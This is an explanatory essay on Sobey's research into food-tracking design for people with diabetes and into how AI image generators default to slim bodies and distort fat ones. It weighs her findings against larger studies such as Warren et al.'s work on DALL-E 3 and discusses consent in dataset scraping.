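The research began with a survey. In *Food Tracking Technologies and Stigma*, Sobey, posting as Aisha_Researcher, asked forum members which technologies they used, and linked the project to a rise in eating disorders among people with diabetes. Some members criticised the survey because it did not distinguish between types of diabetes or ask why people tracked food. Several had tracked it for reasons unrelated to diabetes, including to lose or gain weight. One noted that many people look up the carbohydrate in a meal without keeping any record. A tool designed for such lookups could avoid much of the monitoring that Sobey dislikes.

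Sobey then invited people with diabetes across the UK to join focus groups. Her post, *Research participation request*, asked what would make their lives easier and whether "we - the people concerned" could imagine something better. The researchers offered each participant a £20 gift card, according to the forum thread *(Paid) Research participation request on food information seeking!*. One member with 60 years' experience of type 1 diabetes asked why people did not just read the packet. Sobey answered that this is laborious for a meal with many ingredients, and that fibre, fat and protein also affect how quickly glucose rises. The member replied that life was for living, not for being controlled by apps.

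In November 2025, Sobey said the focus groups were still in progress. Gibson's university profile lists no publication from the project, and neither researcher has announced a finished tool.

Sobey sees a difficulty in participatory design, which gives future users a say in what designers build. Users may ask for features that reflect the social pressure to lose weight. If researchers include a calorie counter because participants want one, they may reproduce what they set out to challenge, but leaving it out means overruling the people they invited. Her Singapore research raised a similar problem, since it was hard to tell a free preference from one the government had encouraged.

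The medical evidence makes this harder, since a person with type 2 diabetes who asks for help losing weight may have a sound clinical reason. Sobey and Gibson could make weight features optional and keep them off by default, so that only users who want them have to see them. Some people may not need a tracker. Diabetes on the Net recommends filling half a plate with vegetables, a quarter with carbohydrate and a quarter with protein, and reports that for type 2 diabetes this controls glucose about as well as formal teaching about carbohydrates.

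## How AI image generators depict larger bodies

An image generator has to fill in every detail that a request leaves open. If a user asks for "a person exercising" without specifying age, skin colour or weight, the picture will still show all three. In *The thinness of GenAI*, Sobey looked at the body size that generators supply when a user doesn't specify one, and at what they produce when a user asks for a fat person.

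### Sobey's test of nine generators

Sobey collected 649 images from nine free generators. She told The Good Robot that she used 20 prompts. Nine described a person doing something ordinary, such as eating or exercising, without mentioning size. Eleven asked for a fat person, for example "a fat person eating". She also tried the terms "obese" and "morbidly obese", so the eleven may have been fat versions of the nine ordinary prompts plus one prompt for each of those terms. Matching the prompts this way changes only the word for size, so a consistent difference between the two sets of images probably comes from that word.

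Nine generators and 20 prompts make 180 combinations, with an average of about 3.6 images for each. Four images per combination would have made 720. Some generators rejected some of the prompts, which may explain part of the shortfall.

Sobey, the paper's only author, used two interpretive methods. In critical visual analysis, a researcher examines what a picture implies about the people in it and their place in society. In reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher goes through the material repeatedly and develops themes from it. The researcher's own judgement is part of this second method, so a second person does not normally code the same images to check whether the two agree.

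Sobey writes in the abstract that none of the generators produced fatness or disability when the prompt did not request a larger body. On the podcast she said that these prompts produced slim bodies "nearly universally". Both statements can be true, because the few bodies that were not slim could have been medium-sized.

How much can be concluded from finding no fat people also depends on the number of images. If the nine ordinary prompts produced their proportional share, they yielded about 290 images, or 32 from each generator. Finding no fat people in 290 images would suggest a true rate of about 1% at most across the nine generators together. The result is less certain for any single generator, because one that showed a fat person in 5% of its images would still have about a one in five chance of showing none in 32.

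Some generators rejected prompts containing the word "fat" but accepted "obese". Sobey thinks this happened because developers assumed that "fat" is harmful, although many fat people find "obese" worse. A filter that blocks a word cannot easily distinguish an insult from a descriptive use, so it also blocks people who, like Sobey, use "fat" as a plain description.

When the generators did produce fat people, the images had fewer positive facial expressions and more mistakes than those from prompts that did not mention size. Some also broke the generators' own content rules. On the podcast, Sobey described cartoonish figures where she had asked for photorealism, and many topless white men. Other images showed extra chins, bodies split down the middle and rolls of flesh that looked like worms. The topless men may explain some of the rule-breaking, since many generators restrict nudity. Instagram's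 moderators had flagged even ordinary photographs of fat women as nudity.

A shortage of suitable training pictures could explain both the slim defaults and the mistakes. Generators learn from images paired with captions, and people who write captions seldom mention that somebody is thin. "A person" therefore becomes associated with thin people, while "a fat person" is associated with a smaller set of pictures whose captions mention size. That set may include many jokes, cartoons and medical images. Sobey's results are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because she examined the generators' output, not their training data.

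Sobey's coding is more reliable for some findings than for others. A body split down the middle is clearly a mistake, but real fat bodies have rolls and double chins, so the coder has to decide which images are realistic and which are distorted. Sobey may be better at this than a researcher whose idea of a fat body comes from cartoons, though another careful coder could still arrive at a different error rate. The finding about facial expressions would be easy to check by cropping the faces and asking people to rate them without seeing the bodies or the prompts.

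### Larger samples and other ways of judging

*Decoding Fatphobia* (Warren, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) relied less on one person's interpretation. The team asked one generator, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, for a "photo of a person who is" followed by one of 40 words, which formed 20 pairs of opposites such as "lazy" and "diligent". They generated 100 images for each word. Four raters scored every person on a scale of drawn figures from 1, extremely thin, to 10, extremely fat, and the team averaged their scores.

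None of the 2,023 people in the images generated from positive words was fat, compared with about 7% of those in the images generated from negative words. This is good support for Sobey's main finding because the sample was much larger and the raters followed a fixed scale.

Warren and colleagues also compared the images with the American population, in which about 73% of adults are overweight or obese. Only 3.4% of the people DALL-E 3 drew looked overweight or obese. Just 2.1% looked obese, compared with 42% of American adults and, according to the World Health Organization, 16% of adults worldwide. The prompts did not ask for Americans, and raters judging by eye may have missed some people whom BMI would class as overweight, but neither point comes close to explaining the gap.

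The evidence that DALL-E 3 linked fatness with bad character is more mixed. People from the negative prompts were heavier on average, at 3.80 on the ten-point scale against 3.26 for the positive prompts. But about a third of all the fat people came from "gluttonous", the only word on the list that plainly refers to eating. Without the pair "gluttonous" and "moderate", the difference falls from about 0.54 to 0.4. Most of the other fat people came from "immoderate", "lazy", "unhealthy" and "greedy". "Disgusting", "sinful" and "immoral" produced none, and "poor" produced the thinnest people, with 87% of them underweight. DALL-E 3 seems to have associated fatness with overindulgence and idleness more than with wickedness in general.

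Their experience also matters for Sobey's finding about refusals. DALL-E 3 often rejected words such as "lazy" and "gross", but the researchers always got an image by rerunning the same request. A generator that rejected "fat" in Sobey's test might also have accepted it on another attempt. To show that a generator always rejects a word, a researcher would need to repeat each rejected prompt several times.

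A team led by Delaney Thibodeau at the University of Toronto tested Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, according to the university's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images*. Some of the team's 300 images showed athletes, but 120 came from neutral requests for a full-body portrait photo of "a female" or "a male". University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* reports that those 120 included no physically disabled people, no women over 40 and no bald men.

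The Toronto researchers recorded body fat and muscularity separately, which showed a difference between the sexes that a study of fatness alone could miss. In an article on PsyPost, they report that 87.5% of the female images showed thin bodies, while 68.4% of the male images showed lean bodies and 54.2% showed muscular ones. The remaining eighth of the female images and nearly a third of the male images were not classed as thin or lean, but the bodies they showed were not necessarily fat. This supports the idea that a set of images can include some variety in size and still leave fat people out.

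The results for disability are also consistent. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, a study of Stable Diffusion, found no disabled people in the images it examined. Its researchers described most of the bodies as "typical", whereas Sobey described the bodies in her images as slim. The images may have differed, or the researchers may have had different ideas of an ordinary body. A fixed scale like the one Warren and colleagues used would help to show which explanation is right.

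In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied beauty more broadly. They asked GPT-4 for positive, negative and neutral words about people's appearance and built 1,496 prompts from them. Three language models expanded each prompt into a longer description. Two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, then produced 5,984 images from the prompts and descriptions. Women and non-binary people who often used social media rated 1,200 of the images. Three people judged each image, and they agreed closely. Lighter skin appeared in 86.5% of the images, and 74% showed people who looked young.

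One of Dinkar and colleagues' results resembles Sobey's finding about content rules. Prompts with traits that GPT-4 had listed as negative, such as "a wide nose", led to more sexualised images, whatever the person's gender. Overall, 22% of the images contained explicit content, even though F-Lite's developers had trained it only on images they considered safe for work. The topless men in Sobey's images may therefore reflect a wider tendency of generators to sexualise people who depart from a beauty standard. But the researchers did not report results for body size separately, so their study cannot show how far this tendency applies to fat people.

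### Whether newer models have changed

Sobey presented her results at a festival in May 2025, so her tests are at least a year and a half old. The DALL-E 3 images are older, since Warren began her study in the summer of 2024, according to Fordham University. OpenAI has since replaced that model in ChatGPT. The free generators Sobey tested may also have been worse than the best paid ones at the time. Newer models generally make far fewer anatomical errors, so her finding about mistakes is probably the most outdated. The slim default need not have changed, because a model can draw bodies more accurately and still produce mostly thin ones.

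As of December 2026, there is no sign that anyone has repeated the body-size test on current models. The closest evidence, on other aspects of appearance, comes from BBC Wales, which tested several AI tools and found that they removed visible differences from people's photographs, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026). The report followed the case of Rhiannon Morgan, whose rare skin condition had disappeared from an AI-edited workplace photograph. Editing pictures of real people is a different task from inventing a person, but the changes went in the same direction.

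Phillippa Diedrichs, a psychologist and body image specialist at the University of the West of England, told the BBC in October 2026 that generators still tend to default to narrow beauty standards unless a user asks for something else. SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) relays her comments, which are informed opinion and include no rate to compare with those of 2024 and 2025.

A retest would require few resources. A researcher could run Sobey's 20 prompts on current models, with 100 images for each, and have several people rate the images on the scale that Warren and colleagues used.

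### The argument about a new normate

Sobey argues that these images are creating a new normate, or standard body. She says that a request for "a person" produces someone thin and non-disabled, which makes thinness seem to need no explanation. Users have to ask for a fat person, and may then get somebody sad or misshapen. As such pictures spread, they shape what Sobey calls "social imaginaries", the shared ideas people have of what others are like and how they live, and leave fat and disabled people out of the general idea of a person.

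Her study measured what the generators produced, but not how many of the images people publish, who sees them, or what viewers come to believe, so the later steps of the argument are inferences.

Calling the problem new requires separate evidence, because advertisers favoured thin models long before image generators existed. A charity that once bought a stock photograph of a slim jogger may now generate one. None of these studies compared generated images with the photographs they replace, which would be necessary to show that AI has narrowed the standard. Sobey's case is stronger for users who want to show fat people. In a photo library they can keep looking for a good picture, but with the generators she tested they might have got one distorted body after another.

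In a short talk at the 2025 re:publica festival, *How Body Standards are Embedded in Generative AI Image Models*, Sobey presented the findings and asked what could be done about them. She also discussed the study in *Generative AI Has a Body Bias*, a podcast episode from Appearance Matters. *Are AI image generators harming our self-esteem?* (Lohmann, 2025), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reported her warning that the images can promote unrealistic ideals and undermine people's confidence.

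The warning about confidence goes furthest beyond Sobey's data. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, calls the findings on generative AI, eating disorders and body image preliminary. It describes a study of 600 students in Pakistan in which those who saw more AI-generated content had lower self-esteem and were less satisfied with their bodies. The students' tendency to compare themselves with others appeared to account for much of the link.

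*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* found a similar association among children in Mexico. Both results are correlations, and may arise because young people who already dislike their bodies spend more time with idealised images. The Mexican study also looked at how children saw AI-altered pictures of themselves, which could affect them differently from pictures of strangers. An experiment could test Sobey's claim more directly by showing one group a generator's default images and another a realistic mix of body sizes, then measuring how each group felt.

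Evidence from older media makes Sobey's concern plausible. Dinkar and colleagues cite research from Fiji, where eating disorders became more common among adolescent girls after television arrived in the mid-1990s. Television may not explain the whole rise, because other things were changing in Fiji at the time.

### Wanting to be seen and not wanting to be scraped

If image generators draw fat people badly because they learned from too few good pictures of them, developers could collect more. Many developers have built their datasets by scraping, or copying images from the web in bulk, usually without asking the people in them. Improving the generated images could therefore mean using more photographs of fat people without their permission.

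Sobey told The Good Robot that a negative image harms a fat person who hoped to see someone like themselves. But she said she was also partly "relieved not to see myself represented", because it suggested that developers might not have scraped pictures of people like her.

The relief may be misplaced. The same generators produced fat people when Sobey asked for them, so their training data must have contained some images of fat bodies. A slim default shows only what a generator produces when the prompt doesn't specify body size. Fat people's photographs may have been used as training data even though most of the results don't show fat people.

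Sobey discusses these depictions in "Generative AI's talent for speaking", a chapter on silence and the non-normative body in the 2026 Routledge book *Artificial Intelligence and Creative Industries*. The title draws on the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, who held that politics concerns what people can see and say, and who has "the talent to speak". Sobey applies this idea to image generators. She argues that as they become common, they define what is normal and in effect speak for everyone else. She accepts that stereotypes help a picture convey its meaning quickly, but they also carry assumptions about the people they depict.

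In the chapter she asks whom generated images silence when someone in the creative industries wants to show a non-normative body, and whether there are workable alternatives. She also considers whether silence could be a form of power and resistance, whereas her 2025 paper treats the absence of fat people mainly as exclusion. If being represented means supplying data to a company that will distort it, staying out of the dataset could be a reasonable choice.

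Silence, in Sobey's sense, is an option only for people who can choose whether to take part. A fat model uses it when she refuses to license her photographs to an AI company. A woman whose holiday pictures a company has already scraped had no such choice, and neither does someone who would like to appear but is left out by the generator. Developers could instead ask fat people for permission to use their photographs and pay them, which would allow better images without scraping. But people would find it hard to withdraw later, because deleting a photograph from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it.
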